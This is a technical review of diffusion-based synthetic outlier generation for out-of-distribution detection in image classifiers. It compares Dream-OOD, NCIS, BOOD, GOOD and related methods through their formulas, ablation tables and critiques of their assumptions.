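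None of this is conclusive, since a token embedding might keep its meaning under a lot of random noise. Anyone who reimplements the method should check which quantity the released code passes to its random number generator, because the noise is almost six times as long under one reading as under the other.

### What the filter and k contribute

Keeping the candidate with the largest k-NN distance is meant to ensure that the outlier is far from the data, but this probably has little effect in 768 dimensions. Most of the distance from the class comes from the amount of noise. The length of the noise varies by only about 2.5% between draws, so even if the filter always kept the longest of 100 draws, the angle at a setting of 0.03 would increase by less than two degrees under either reading. The filter can also favour noise that points away from the training images, but random noise is nearly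 perpendicular to any such direction, so the candidates differ little in that respect too.

This may explain why the choice of k makes little difference. Du and colleagues tried values from 100 to 500 and found the detector insensitive to k. They report the same for Dream-ID, where accuracy was between 88.35% and 88.51% for k up to 400. At k = 500 it fell to 87.72%, only 0.44 points above training without generated images, so their claim slightly overstates Dream-ID's insensitivity to k.

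### Noise, learned noise and interpolation

If the outliers come mainly from the noise, the trained encoder may be unnecessary. One could instead add noise to the token embedding or mix the tokens of two classes. Du and colleagues tested both alternatives, along with a version in which training adjusts the noise to push the outliers away from the features of known images. They generated the same number of images with each method and tuned the alternatives' settings, choosing 0.03 for the Gaussian noise and an equal mixture for the interpolation.

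| Embedding for the outlier | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token plus Gaussian noise | 89.91 | 88.83 | 45.33 |
| Token plus learned noise | 91.45 | 87.72 | 48.05 |
| Mixture of two class tokens | 90.82 | 87.09 | 43.36 |
| Dream-OOD | 92.02 | 90.15 | 40.31 |

Dream-OOD has the best result in every column, and all three rivals do better than disjoint class names. Its lead is small on ImageNet-100, where learned noise is within 0.6 points of it and Dream-OOD's own AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.4 over three runs. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 is three points lower than the best rival's.

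The sample pictures suggest why the other methods fall short. Adding Gaussian noise to the token tends to produce either a picture of the original class or something far from it. Learned noise produces pictures unrelated to the class. Mixing the tokens of two classes tends to give an ordinary picture of a known class instead of a blend. This suggests that Dream-OOD does better because it starts from actual images near the edge of a class, while a token gives no information about where the edge is.

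Training on the interpolated pictures as outliers lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 80.19%, the value for the energy score without any outliers, to 43.36%. This is surprising, because if most of these pictures still show known classes, training on them should make detection worse. Every kind of generated picture lowered FPR95 by at least 30 points, and the choice of embedding accounts for less than 10 more. Some of the 30 points may come from properties unrelated to class that generated pictures share with the OOD test sets. Resizing is one candidate, because Doorenbos and colleagues found that it strongly affects CIFAR-100 results.

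### Two spaces that need not agree

Doorenbos and colleagues accept the general plan of Dream-OOD but object to the space in which it samples. Dream-OOD trains its encoder to match images with tokens, without using the diffusion model. Stable Diffusion might therefore draw something other than a hen from an embedding well inside the encoder's hen cluster, or an ordinary hen from one outside it. The density of the encoder's embeddings is then a poor guide to where the generated images change.

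The loss doesn't necessarily place an image embedding on its class's token, because it compares the embedding's similarity to that token with its similarity to the others. Suppose two classes have tokens of length 1 at +30 and −30 degrees from a horizontal axis. An image embedding of the first class that coincides with its token has similarities of 1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.5. An embedding of the same length at +90 degrees has similarities of 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1, so its loss is lower even though it is 60 degrees from its own token. At a temperature of 0.1 both losses are tiny (about 0.007 and 0.00005), so training may stop long before the embedding reaches +90 degrees. Still, once the classes are separated, the loss does not keep the embedding close to its token.

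Their second objection is that Dream-OOD fits a spherical Gaussian to each class, with no evidence that prompt embeddings are distributed that way. This objection is less accurate, because Dream-OOD picks its anchors by k-NN distance, which assumes no particular shape. But its noise is spherical, so it spreads equally in directions where hens vary a lot and directions where they hardly vary.

### Embedding images through the diffusion model

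The method that Doorenbos and colleagues propose, NCIS (non-linear class-wise invariant sampling), does away with the separate encoder. For each training image $x$ with label y, it looks for the vector $e$ that best helps Stable Diffusion reproduce that image:

$$\arg\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t, t, e) \rVert^2 + R(e, e_y).$$

The first term is the usual training loss of a diffusion model, the error in the network's noise prediction, but here the network's weights stay fixed and the optimisation changes only the condition $e$. The second term, $R$, keeps $e$ close to the token embedding $e_y$ of the label.

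In practice, NCIS has no explicit formula for $R$. It starts $e$ at the token for, say, "leopard" and makes only three gradient updates, each with a batch of 32 noisy versions of the photograph, so $e$ can't move far from the token. Researchers use a similar technique to teach a diffusion model a particular person or object from a few photographs, but NCIS computes one vector per training image and uses all the vectors from a class to describe that class.

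Doorenbos and colleagues interpret $e$ as the most probable condition given the image, with the starting point acting as a prior. This interpretation is approximate because the noise-prediction loss is only approximately a likelihood, and three updates may capture little more than the broad appearance of a photograph. The gradient does pass through the denoising network, so a change in $e$ affects the loss only if it affects the network's predictions. Dream-OOD's encoder has no such constraint. The procedure requires a lot of computation, about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs for CIFAR-100.

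### What the images of a class have in common

NCIS uses these vectors to describe the region that each class occupies and find its edge. It does this with invariants, which *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) defines as functions that equal zero at every training point but may take other values elsewhere. If an invariant is far from zero at a new point, that point lacks something that all the training points have in common. Because real data are noisy, the method uses functions that are nearly zero on the training set.

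The simplest invariants are linear. If points lie close to a flat plane, their distance from the plane is an invariant. Principal component analysis, which sorts directions by how much the data vary along them, finds this invariant as a direction with almost no variance. This method fails for curved data. The points (a, b) = (1, 1), (4, 2) and (9, 3) all satisfy a = b², but no straight line passes through them. The expression a − b² is a non-linear invariant of this set.

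A neural network can learn such a function, but without a constraint it would learn a useless one that outputs zero for every input. Doorenbos and colleagues prevent this with a volume-preserving network. It has as many outputs as inputs, every step is reversible, and no step expands or shrinks volume, so it can't map all points to zero. Training pushes the first K outputs towards zero for the training points, while the remaining outputs can represent the variation within the data.

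The network alternates between two kinds of layer. A rotation layer rotates the space and shifts it. A coupling layer splits the vector into two parts and adds to the first part an amount that a small neural network computes from the second:

$$(x_a, x_b) \mapsto (x_a + t(x_b),\; x_b).$$

In the example, the coupling layer could learn $t(b) = -b^2$. It would map (1, 1), (4, 2) and (9, 3) to (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), so the first output is the invariant and the second distinguishes the points. Subtracting $t(b)$ from the first output reverses the step. A point chosen just off the curve in the new coordinates, such as (0.5, 2), therefore maps back to (4.5, 2), which lies slightly off the original curve.

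Preserving volume doesn't rule out every shortcut. A map that shrinks one coordinate tenfold and stretches another tenfold preserves volume, but it makes the first output look ten times more constant than it is. The 2024 paper on non-linear invariants discourages this with a second loss, which sets the K invariant outputs to zero, runs the network backwards, and compares the result with the original points. If a coordinate had only been shrunk, setting it to zero would lose information, and the reconstructed points would differ from the originals. Doorenbos and colleagues added this loss because it made training more stable and improved results. Their description of NCIS mentions only the first loss, so it is less clear what prevents the shortcut there.

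NCIS also conditions the network on the class by feeding the class label to the small network in every coupling layer, so one network can bend the space differently for leopards than for hamsters. To choose K, Doorenbos and colleagues count the principal components that together account for less than 2% of the variance within a class, and average the count over classes. The detector's error changed little for variance thresholds up to about 10%.

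### Sampling in the tails

After the network has straightened out each class, a Gaussian distribution can describe it. NCIS maps all the embeddings of a class through the network and computes their mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$. The distribution it samples from is

$$\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\; \Sigma_y + \lambda I).$$

The method draws vectors from this Gaussian and keeps only those with low likelihood. The reversed network maps each one to an embedding in the conditioning space. Because the network preserves volume, each embedding has the same density there as its vector has in the straightened space. Stable Diffusion then generates an image from the prompt "A high-quality image of a …", with the new embedding as the last word.

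The number λ adds the same variance in every dimension. Without it, the Gaussian would have no width in many directions, because the 500 training images per class in CIFAR-100 are too few to determine a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions. The value of λ also controls how difficult the outliers are.

For instance, suppose an invariant output has a variance of 0.0000001 within a class and an ordinary output has a variance of 0.001. At λ = 0.00001, the default used by Doorenbos and colleagues, the spread of the invariant output becomes about ten times wider, while that of the ordinary output grows by only 0.5%. The samples still vary as leopards do, and they depart from the class mostly in the properties that all leopards share. Dream-OOD, by contrast, uses $\sigma^2$ to add the same noise in every direction, with no term for the covariance of the class.

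Sample images move further from the class as λ increases. Detection on CIFAR-100, measured with 3,200 outliers, generally improved as λ decreased to about 0.000001, then got worse. Doorenbos and colleagues attribute the decline to outliers that are too similar to the training data. In Dream-OOD, too much noise also hurt detection. These results show that outliers work best when they are neither too easy to tell from the training data nor too close to it. The default λ is ten times the best value in this test, which suggests that Doorenbos and colleagues did not tune it closely to these test sets.

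Doorenbos and colleagues show randomly chosen images from Dream-OOD and NCIS side by side. For CIFAR-100, the Dream-OOD images, which come from its official repository, bear little resemblance to the class they started from. The NCIS images include a leopard-print boot in place of a leopard, and a green clay hamster. The boot is a good near miss, since it has a leopard's markings but is clearly not a leopard. The clay hamster is more debatable, since it might still count as a hamster.

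The unrecognisable Dream-OOD pictures do not settle whether 0.03 is a variance. If it is, the sampled vectors lie 78 degrees from their anchors, which would produce such pictures, but a mismatch between the encoder's space and the conditioning space would also produce them with much less noise. In addition, 0.03 is the best setting for ImageNet-100, and the CIFAR-100 pictures may have been made with a different one.

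Both methods also assume that an embedding in a low-density region decodes into a picture from outside the class, but low density alone doesn't guarantee this. A rare embedding can represent an unusual leopard, such as one seen from behind or partly hidden, and the training images contain no information about which unusual pictures a person would still call a leopard. Detection drops at very small λ, as would be expected if many of the outliers still belonged to the class.

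### Which step of NCIS gained most

Doorenbos and colleagues added the parts of NCIS one at a time on CIFAR-100, training with 6,400 outliers in each case. All rows in the table use bilinear interpolation to shrink the generated images. FPR95 is the mean over the five OOD test sets.

| Embeddings | How the outliers are sampled | FPR95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD's encoder | k-NN anchors plus noise | 33.5 | |
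| Dream-OOD's encoder | Tails of a Gaussian, linear invariants | 29.5 | −4.0 |
| Optimised through the diffusion model | Tails of a Gaussian, linear invariants | 20.2 | −9.3 |
| Optimised through the diffusion model | Tails after the volume-preserving network | 18.6 | −1.6 |

The new embeddings account for 9.3 of the 14.9 points. This is good evidence for the objection to Dream-OOD's encoder, because the second and third rows use the same sampling method and differ only in the embedding space. Sampling from the tails of a Gaussian instead of adding spherical noise to an anchor added another four points, which fits the idea that the direction of the departure matters.

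The volume-preserving network, the most elaborate part of the method, added 1.6 points. The table has no standard deviations, but the full method on CIFAR-100 varied by 0.8 points over three runs, so the gain could be partly chance. Someone who wants most of the benefit could use only the linear invariants, which are much simpler to implement. The order of the steps may also matter. No row combines the volume-preserving network with Dream-OOD's embeddings, where the clusters might be more or less curved than in the conditioning space.

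These percentages are not directly comparable with the 40.31% that Du and colleagues report for Dream-OOD, because they trained with 100,000 outliers instead of 6,400. The results also depend on how the images are resized. With a different resizing method, the first row's FPR95 was 48.8%, a change as large as that from all three improvements together.

Unlike Dream-OOD, NCIS needs Stable Diffusion to embed the training images as well as to generate the outliers. Doorenbos and colleagues name the fixed image decoder as a limitation for fields such as medical imaging, where it can't produce realistic pictures. They suggest using a diffusion model trained on images from the field but haven't tested this.

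## Steering outliers to the classifier's decision boundary

Dream-OOD and NCIS sample outliers from regions where few training images fall. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that these regions have no explicit relationship to the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes. For example, an unusual leopard photograph may lie far from most other leopards without being close to the tigers. Their method, BOOD, moves an embedding until the predicted class changes. GOOD, from Gao and colleagues, uses the classifier to push the image away from the known classes while the diffusion model generates it, without changing the embedding.

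### Why nearby outliers should teach more

The argument for using outliers close to the known classes comes from the training loss. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) train with a penalty of max(0, m − E)² on each outlier, where E is its energy and m is a margin. If the margin is −7, an outlier with an energy of −5 has no penalty and doesn't change the classifier. An outlier with an energy of −12 has a penalty of 25, so training raises its energy. Images that look nothing like the known classes soon reach energies above the margin, and then they only add training time.

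Ming and colleagues tested this with real photographs. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, they drew a pool of 400,000 outliers from a low-resolution version of ImageNet and trained on 50,000 of them at a time. To choose the 50,000, they fitted a function f(x) for the log-odds that x is an outlier and gave each picture the boundary score −|f(x)|, which is highest where the odds are even. Before each pass through the data, they drew f at random from the versions that fitted the recent features, instead of using a single best estimate, so that an early error in f wouldn't keep affecting which pictures were chosen.

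| Outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier | FPR95 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.25 | 5.0 h |
| Random choice, three times as many | 19.19 | 8.9 h |
| Choice by the classifier's current confidence | 19.96 | 7.4 h |
| Highest boundary scores | 15.14 | 10.3 h |

Tripling the number of random outliers barely changed FPR95, while choosing them by boundary score lowered it by four points. The standard deviation for the last row was 1.2 over five runs, so the gain is probably real. The third row is an earlier method that also selects hard outliers but relies entirely on the current classifier, and it did no better than random choice. Selecting hard outliers therefore seems to help only when the boundary is estimated well.

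Ming and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified case in which known features follow a Gaussian centred on μ, outliers follow one centred on −μ, and the classifier's direction is the difference between the two sample averages. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, and this limit falls as the outliers move closer to the boundary. But the limit is vacuous for ordinary outliers drawn from their own Gaussian, so the theorem can't show that they do worse than outliers near the boundary.

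A direct calculation suggests that ordinary outliers give a lower error in this model than outliers on the boundary. With 768 dimensions, 100 samples of each kind, and centres three standard deviations from the boundary, the error is about 0.6% with ordinary outliers and about 3.4% with outliers exactly on the boundary. The classifier in the theorem averages its outliers, so even distant ones help orient it correctly. The argument for nearby outliers depends on a loss that ignores outliers once they are easy to classify, as the margin penalty does.

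Ming and colleagues could choose from 400,000 photographs, but a collection may contain nothing close enough to the decision boundary. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) assumes that collecting boundary outliers in advance is impractical, so it extrapolates an existing collection towards the known classes. Generating the outliers requires no existing collection.

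The word "boundary" is also ambiguous. The function f defines a surface between known images and outliers, while BOOD uses the surface between one known class and another, and the two can be far apart. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the leopard cluster has a side that faces the tigers and other sides that face no known class. A leopard-print boot could lie off one of those other sides, far from anywhere the prediction changes. Liao and colleagues cite POEM for the value of outliers near the decision boundaries between classes, but POEM's experiment concerns the boundary between known and unknown data.

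### Counting the steps to the boundary

BOOD reuses Dream-OOD's text-conditioned latent space and its way of decoding an embedding into a picture. Its classifier compares an image feature with every class token and predicts the class whose token has the largest cosine similarity. From there it works as follows:

1. Take the feature z of a training image with label y and move it in small steps that increase the classification loss ℓ:
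$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{z^{(k)}}\, \ell\big(f(z^{(k)}), y\big)\right).$$
2. Stop when the predicted class is no longer y, or after K = 100 steps. The number of steps is the feature's distance to the boundary.
3. Do this for all training features and keep the 5% with the smallest distances.
4. Push each of these across the boundary again, then continue for c = 2 more steps.
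5. Put the result in the prompt in place of the class token and run Stable Diffusion.

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every step changes all 768 components by exactly α = 0.015, up or down, and has length 0.015 × √768, or about 0.42. Because the steps are equal in length, the counts are comparable between features. The counts are whole numbers, so many features will tie. Liao and colleagues prefer a small α because it separates features more finely.

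A step of 0.42 is large if the features have length 1, as they do in the training loss. One step at right angles to the feature would turn it by 23 degrees, and five steps in the same direction would turn it by 64 degrees, so nearly every feature should have changed class within five steps. But Liao and colleagues compared values of K from 5 to 400 and concluded that K has to be fairly large for most features to cross the boundary. This suggests that the features they perturb are longer than 1. A step turns a feature of length 10 by only 2.4 degrees. Anyone reimplementing BOOD should check the feature length before copying α = 0.015.

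For CIFAR-100, the selection keeps 5% of the features from 50,000 training images, or 2,500. Liao and colleagues report that storing them takes 7.32 MB, which matches the size of 2,500 vectors of 768 four-byte numbers. They generate 100,000 images, about 40 from each feature, and images from the same feature differ only in the diffusion model's random starting noise. They tried keeping 2.5% to 20% of the features and found 5% best. They think keeping fewer limits the variety of the outliers, and keeping more brings in features from deeper inside the classes.

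One flaw in the procedure as written is that it selects training images the classifier already gets wrong, because their distance is 0. If a tiger photograph is mislabelled as a leopard, the extra steps push its feature away from "leopard", but the feature may well still represent a tiger. A ResNet-34, which Liao and colleagues use, usually fits its CIFAR-100 training labels almost perfectly, so such cases should be rare, but it would be easy, and safer, to discard features with a distance of 0.

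### What the selection and the push contribute

Liao and colleagues compared BOOD with versions that lack one of its parts or replace it. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100.

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, pushed across the boundary | 44.26 | 89.79 |
| Features moved away from the centre of their class | 40.51 | 91.63 |
| Features moved by Gaussian noise | 18.99 | 95.04 |
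| Full BOOD | 10.67 | 97.42 |

Pushing random features across the boundary gave a higher FPR95 than Dream-OOD's 40.31%, so crossing the boundary isn't enough. A typical feature lies well inside its class and needs many steps to cross. By then, following the classifier's gradient may have moved it far from all the real data. A feature that starts close to the boundary needs few steps, so it stays near the real data.

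The most informative result comes from using Gaussian noise, which Liao and colleagues present as a replacement for the push alone, so this version presumably starts from the same selected features. If so, choosing features near the boundary and adding plain noise already gives 18.99%, and the signed gradient improves this by 8.3 points. Dream-OOD also adds noise, but to anchors with a large k-NN distance, so the 21-point gap between it and the noise version of BOOD would come mostly from the choice of anchors. The encoder's training temperature, which is 1 in BOOD instead of 0.1, could also explain some of the gap.

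Moving features away from the centre of their class did much worse than noise. Features moved this way may not approach another class, so the result fits the idea that outliers between classes are especially useful. The features may also have moved too far, but Liao and colleagues don't report how far each version moved them.

Detection also depended on the number of extra steps, c, and was best at 2 among values from 0 to 5. According to Liao and colleagues, too few steps may not move the feature far enough from the known data, while too many may make it "step into the ID region". In their sample pictures, more steps gradually turned the image into another class or into something outside the known data. The noise in Dream-OOD and λ in NCIS involve the same trade-off.

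### Landing inside the neighbouring class

The obvious objection to BOOD is that its classifier has no region for "none of these". It assigns every vector to the class whose token is closest in angle, so a leopard feature that crosses the boundary is classified as a tiger or some other known class.

A simplified case shows how serious this could be. Suppose the leopard and tiger tokens are 60 degrees apart, so the boundary is 30 degrees from each. A leopard feature lies 29 degrees from its own token, on the side facing the tiger token, and the gradient points straight at the tiger token throughout. The first step crosses the boundary, and two more steps follow. If the gradient's components are spread like Gaussian noise, about 80% of the length of a signed step goes along the gradient, and the rest of the step is perpendicular to it. The table shows where the feature ends up.

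| Length of the feature | Angle to the leopard token | Angle to the tiger token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76° | 31° |
| 10 | 35° | 26° |

In both cases, the feature ends up about as close to the tiger token as the photograph was to the leopard token at the start. If angle alone determined what Stable Diffusion generated, many of these outliers would be tigers labelled as unfamiliar. The sideways part of the step probably helps prevent this, since it moves the feature out of the plane that contains the two tokens.

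Du and colleagues tried mixing two class tokens, and the resulting images mostly showed a known class, which is some evidence for the objection. But BOOD starts from image features instead of tokens, and an image near the boundary is often already ambiguous.

The detection results suggest that BOOD avoids producing mainly images of the neighbouring class. When Liao and colleagues decoded the selected features without pushing them across the decision boundary, the detector failed almost completely, as one would expect from training on known classes as outliers. Pushing the same features across the boundary gave the best result in the table. If most of the pushed features had decoded into the neighbouring class, the detector should have failed in a similar way. A sizeable minority of the images could still show that class, and Liao and colleagues don't count how many show a known class.

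They concede that the classifier can misjudge vectors unlike its training data, so it may detect a crossing in the wrong place, which leads to poor outliers. They also describe c as difficult to tune and suggest finding a way to set it automatically. The best value probably varies from class to class, since one that suits the gap between leopards and tigers may not suit the gap between leopards and bicycles.

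### Pushing the picture during denoising

Gao and colleagues argue that perturbing the embedding is the wrong approach no matter how one chooses the direction, partly because the whole denoising process lies between the embedding and the picture, so a small change in the embedding can cause a large and unpredictable change in the picture. The result may be unrelated to the class or indistinguishable from a known image. Doorenbos and colleagues instead blame Dream-OOD's sampling method and still steer by the embedding.

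The evidence for this criticism is mixed. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with examples but don't measure how much a picture changes as its embedding changes more. Adding noise to class tokens did have this effect. But Dream-OOD's pictures moved away from the class gradually as the noise increased, so changing the embedding has at least some predictable effect on average.

Their second criticism is that embedding methods vary what the picture shows but neglect other kinds of shift, such as a change of style or domain. Whether that is a fault depends on what the detector is for. A cartoon of a mouse differs from the training photographs but still shows a mouse, so training on it as an outlier is counterproductive if the classifier should recognise it.

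GOOD uses an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes and needs no special encoder. It steers the picture with one of two scores. The first is the energy. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x E(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\, \nabla_x f_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is the logit for class k and $p_k$ is its softmax probability. The gradient is minus the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by how probable each class is. With the logits (10, 2, 1), the weight on the first class is 0.9995, so moving the image along the gradient reduces almost only that logit. With the logits (3, 3, 3), it reduces all three equally.

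Steering towards higher energy avoids the objection to BOOD, at least by the classifier's measure. BOOD raises the classification loss for "leopard", and an image confidently classified as "tiger" has a high leopard loss. But that image has low energy, because one large logit is enough to make the energy low. Raising the energy therefore moves a picture away from every class the classifier recognises, including "tiger". *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also steers with an energy gradient, but uses it to refine the starting noise of a model that repaints part of a real photograph.

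The energy comes from the classifier, which matters because an image can apparently be improbable under a diffusion model for reasons unrelated to its class. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) changes the denoising process to produce images with a low likelihood under the diffusion model's own distribution. Its CIFAR-10 samples did have lower likelihoods, but they still looked like ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

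The second score is the k-NN distance in the classifier's feature space. GOOD stores the feature vectors of the training images, scaled to length 1. For a new image with features h(x), it computes z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, finds the k-th nearest stored vector $z_{(k)}$, and uses the gradient

$$\nabla_x D_k(x) = \frac{2}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}\,\big(z - z_{(k)}\big)\cdot \nabla_x h(x).$$

This changes the image so that its features move directly away from that neighbour. Strictly, the formula is the gradient of the squared distance with the length of h(x) held fixed, so the push strengthens as the distance grows. The value of k had little effect on the energies of the generated images.

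A classifier trained on clean photographs can't judge the noisy image in the middle of denoising, so GOOD scores the model's current estimate of the finished picture. At each step t, with noisy image $x_t$, it does the following:

1. Predict the noise $\hat\epsilon$ with the usual text guidance.
2. Use $\hat\epsilon$ to estimate the clean image $x_{0|t}$, as in ordinary denoising.
3. Score $x_{0|t}$ with the classifier, using the energy or the k-NN distance as G.
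4. Compute two pushes,
$$\Delta_t = \rho_t \nabla_{x_t} G(x_{0|t}), \qquad \Delta_0 = \mu_t \nabla_{x_{0|t}} G(x_{0|t}).$$
5. Take the normal denoising step and add $\Delta_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t} + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\Delta_0$ to the result, where $\alpha_t$ is the ratio of $\bar\alpha_t$ to $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$.

The gradient for $\Delta_0$ stops at the estimated picture, so $\Delta_0$ changes that picture directly, in whatever way the classifier responds to most. The gradient for $\Delta_t$ continues back through the denoising network, so it reflects how a change in the noisy image would affect the finished picture. This probably discourages changes that raise the score without altering anything visible. Gao and colleagues found that ρ affected the energy of the finished images more strongly than μ did. Both strengths increase as the picture becomes clearer, because early estimates contain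 little that the classifier can use.

GOOD takes this procedure from an existing framework for steering diffusion models without retraining them. The framework also smooths the score by averaging it over slightly noisy copies of the estimate, which makes the gradient more stable. Gao and colleagues report the amount of smoothing inconsistently, giving 0.1 for CIFAR and 0.001 for ImageNet in one place and the reverse in another.

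Their appendix also contains a sign error that matters more. It defines the quantity to maximise as exp(E) but sets this equal to the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is exp(−E). Implementing the sum would steer the images towards the known classes.

### Starting near a class and mixing the step sizes

The classifier's gradient sets the direction in which the image moves, but not where it starts. Stable Diffusion can generate almost anything, so without a prompt it would often start far from the known classes and produce outliers that are too easy to detect. GOOD therefore prompts it with "A high-quality image of the …" and a known class name. The prompt pulls the image towards that class while the gradient pushes it away, and the result depends on the balance between them.

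Weak pushes produce images whose energies overlap those of real validation images, while strong ones produce clearly higher energies and change the style, domain and content of the pictures. Gao and colleagues use many settings instead of looking for a single best one. For the energy score, they use all 25 combinations of five values of ρ and five values of μ (0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5). Five images per class at each setting give 12,500 outliers for ImageNet-100. For the k-NN score, they set ρ equal to μ, use seven values from 0.2 to 4, and generate 15 images per class at each, for another 10,500.

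The mixture should cover outliers of every difficulty, from pictures that barely differ from the class to obvious outliers, and it avoids tuning a parameter like Dream-OOD's noise or BOOD's c. However, the weakest settings will presumably produce some ordinary pictures of the prompted class. At ρ = μ = 0.1, a hen prompt very likely gives a hen, which GOOD includes among the outliers. Only 500 of the 12,500 images come from that setting, but neighbouring settings may have the same problem.

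Strong energy guidance produces images with surreal colours, unnatural materials and distorted scenes, though the shape of the class often remains. Guidance with the k-NN distance produces more realistic images with unusual details, such as cats with distorted fur patterns and birds in unfamiliar postures. Gao and colleagues found that the comb, feathers and claws were often the parts of the hen images that affected the score most. The k-NN score risks producing images that still belong to the original class, such as a bird in an unfamiliar posture, and NCIS and Dream-OOD face the same risk in low-density regions.

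Gao and colleagues tested the direction of the push more directly in a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on five of the ten classes and steered a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Without steering, the samples spread over all the data. Steering towards low energy gathered them in the clusters of the five known classes, and steering towards high energy moved them away from those clusters. The energy gradient therefore leads out of the known classes when the generator can also produce other images. The test is easy, though, because the generator had learned only ten classes, so the other five were the natural alternative.

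Image resolution also affects the steering. For CIFAR-100, the gradient passes back through a step that shrinks the generated image to the classifier's 32 by 32 pixels. The version of the generator that generates 128 by 128 images gave an average FPR95 of 19.50%, compared with 25.66% for the 512 by 512 version. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the information lost when a larger image is shrunk.

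### What each kind of guidance adds

Gao and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 detectors with outliers from one score or from both. All detectors in the table use the energy score at test time, so the differences between them come from the training outliers.

| Training outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.68 | 89.46 | 87.64 |
| Energy guidance | 32.23 | 92.29 | 86.98 |
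| k-NN guidance | 32.93 | 91.98 | 87.24 |
| Both | 30.82 | 92.81 | 87.16 |

Either kind of guidance lowers FPR95 by about 16 points, and using both lowers it by another 1.4 to 2.1 points. The classifier seems to learn much the same thing from both kinds of image, though they look very different. Part of the small extra gain may come from having more images, if the combined run used all 23,000 and the others used only their own 12,500 or 10,500.

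Gao and colleagues write that leaving out either type of guidance raises FPR95 from 17.70% to over 32%. The 17.70% run also replaced the energy score at test time with one that combines energy and k-NN distance, so most of the difference does not come from the outliers. Every reported run with guided outliers also uses a mixture of step sizes, so the results don't show whether the mixture does better than a single well-chosen setting of ρ and μ.

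## Altering the object in a real training image

Most of the methods so far use the diffusion model to generate the whole outlier, including the background. RODEO instead adds noise to a real training image and then steers it towards another word. Four other methods also start from a real photograph and change an object in it, while trying to preserve the rest of the picture, which is called the nuisance because it doesn't determine the class.

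Keeping the source photograph's background in the outlier is meant to make the classifier tell the two apart by the object. If outliers and known images had different backgrounds, the classifier could satisfy the training loss using the background alone.

### Why the background should stay the same

Classifiers often use an image's background to identify the object in it. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate water with waterbirds and so labels a boat on water a waterbird with high confidence. The paper calls an image spurious OOD if it contains the surroundings of a known class but none of the features that define the class, and non-spurious OOD if it contains neither. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses this division and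 notes that classifiers rely on features that are statistically informative but not part of the object.

Ordinary outliers do little to stop a classifier from relying on the rule "water means waterbird". A picture of a toaster in a kitchen is consistent with that rule, so training on it doesn't weaken the rule. Replacing the bird with a boat in a training image of a waterbird on a lake produces an outlier that contradicts the rule.

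*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes defining near-OOD images as those that are perceptually similar to the known data but differ in meaning, and edited photographs also fit this definition. A known class in an unfamiliar style should not count as OOD. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* criticises benchmarks that reward a detector for telling CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. A classifier trained on outliers that all share a distinctive style may learn to make this kind of distinction.

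An unfamiliar background is a useful clue for far-OOD images, so a detector that ignored backgrounds entirely might do worse on them.

### Partly noising an image and changing its label

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Semantic-Discrepant Outlier Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried this on CIFAR-10 without using its class labels. One of them describes the procedure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Synthetic Outlier Generation Part 1* (Yoon, 2024):

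1. A clustering method sorts the training images into groups, and the group numbers serve as labels.
2. A diffusion model learns from scratch to draw CIFAR-10 images of a given group.
3. The method adds noise to a training image, but for far fewer steps than would destroy it.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise under the label of a different, randomly chosen group.

The resulting picture keeps most of the old background but contains a damaged object. Yoon's examples include a car without wheels, a bird with four legs and a dog with a bird's beak. Unlike the methods that use Stable Diffusion, this one uses no pictures from outside CIFAR-10.

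Stopping the noise early is supposed to damage the object more than the background. The argument is that noise is equally strong at every level of detail, while most of the variation in photographs is in broad patches. If the image and the noise have equal weight and the noise has a variance of 1, a broad change from dark to light with a variance of 10 remains clearly visible, but fine detail with a variance of 0.01 disappears. The model then has to generate new detail using the new label.

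This separates an object from its background only roughly, because backgrounds can contain fine detail, such as blades of grass, and objects can have coarse features, such as the outline of a car. The amount of noise also has to be about right. With too little, a bird stays a bird, and with too much it becomes an ordinary dog, so training would use an image from a known group as an outlier.

The detector reached an AUROC of 98% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, which is high for such similar images. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85.6% on the same pair of datasets. The 98% depends on the new detector's loss and test score as well as its outliers. The loss has one term that separates known images from outliers and two that predict group labels. The test score includes the share of outliers among the k training points nearest to the test image.

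### Separate guidance for object and background

*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to large photographs. Its method, SONA, replaces the small diffusion model with Stable Diffusion and the group labels with text prompts. The new prompt names a class outside the known ones, so completely changing the object no longer produces a known class.

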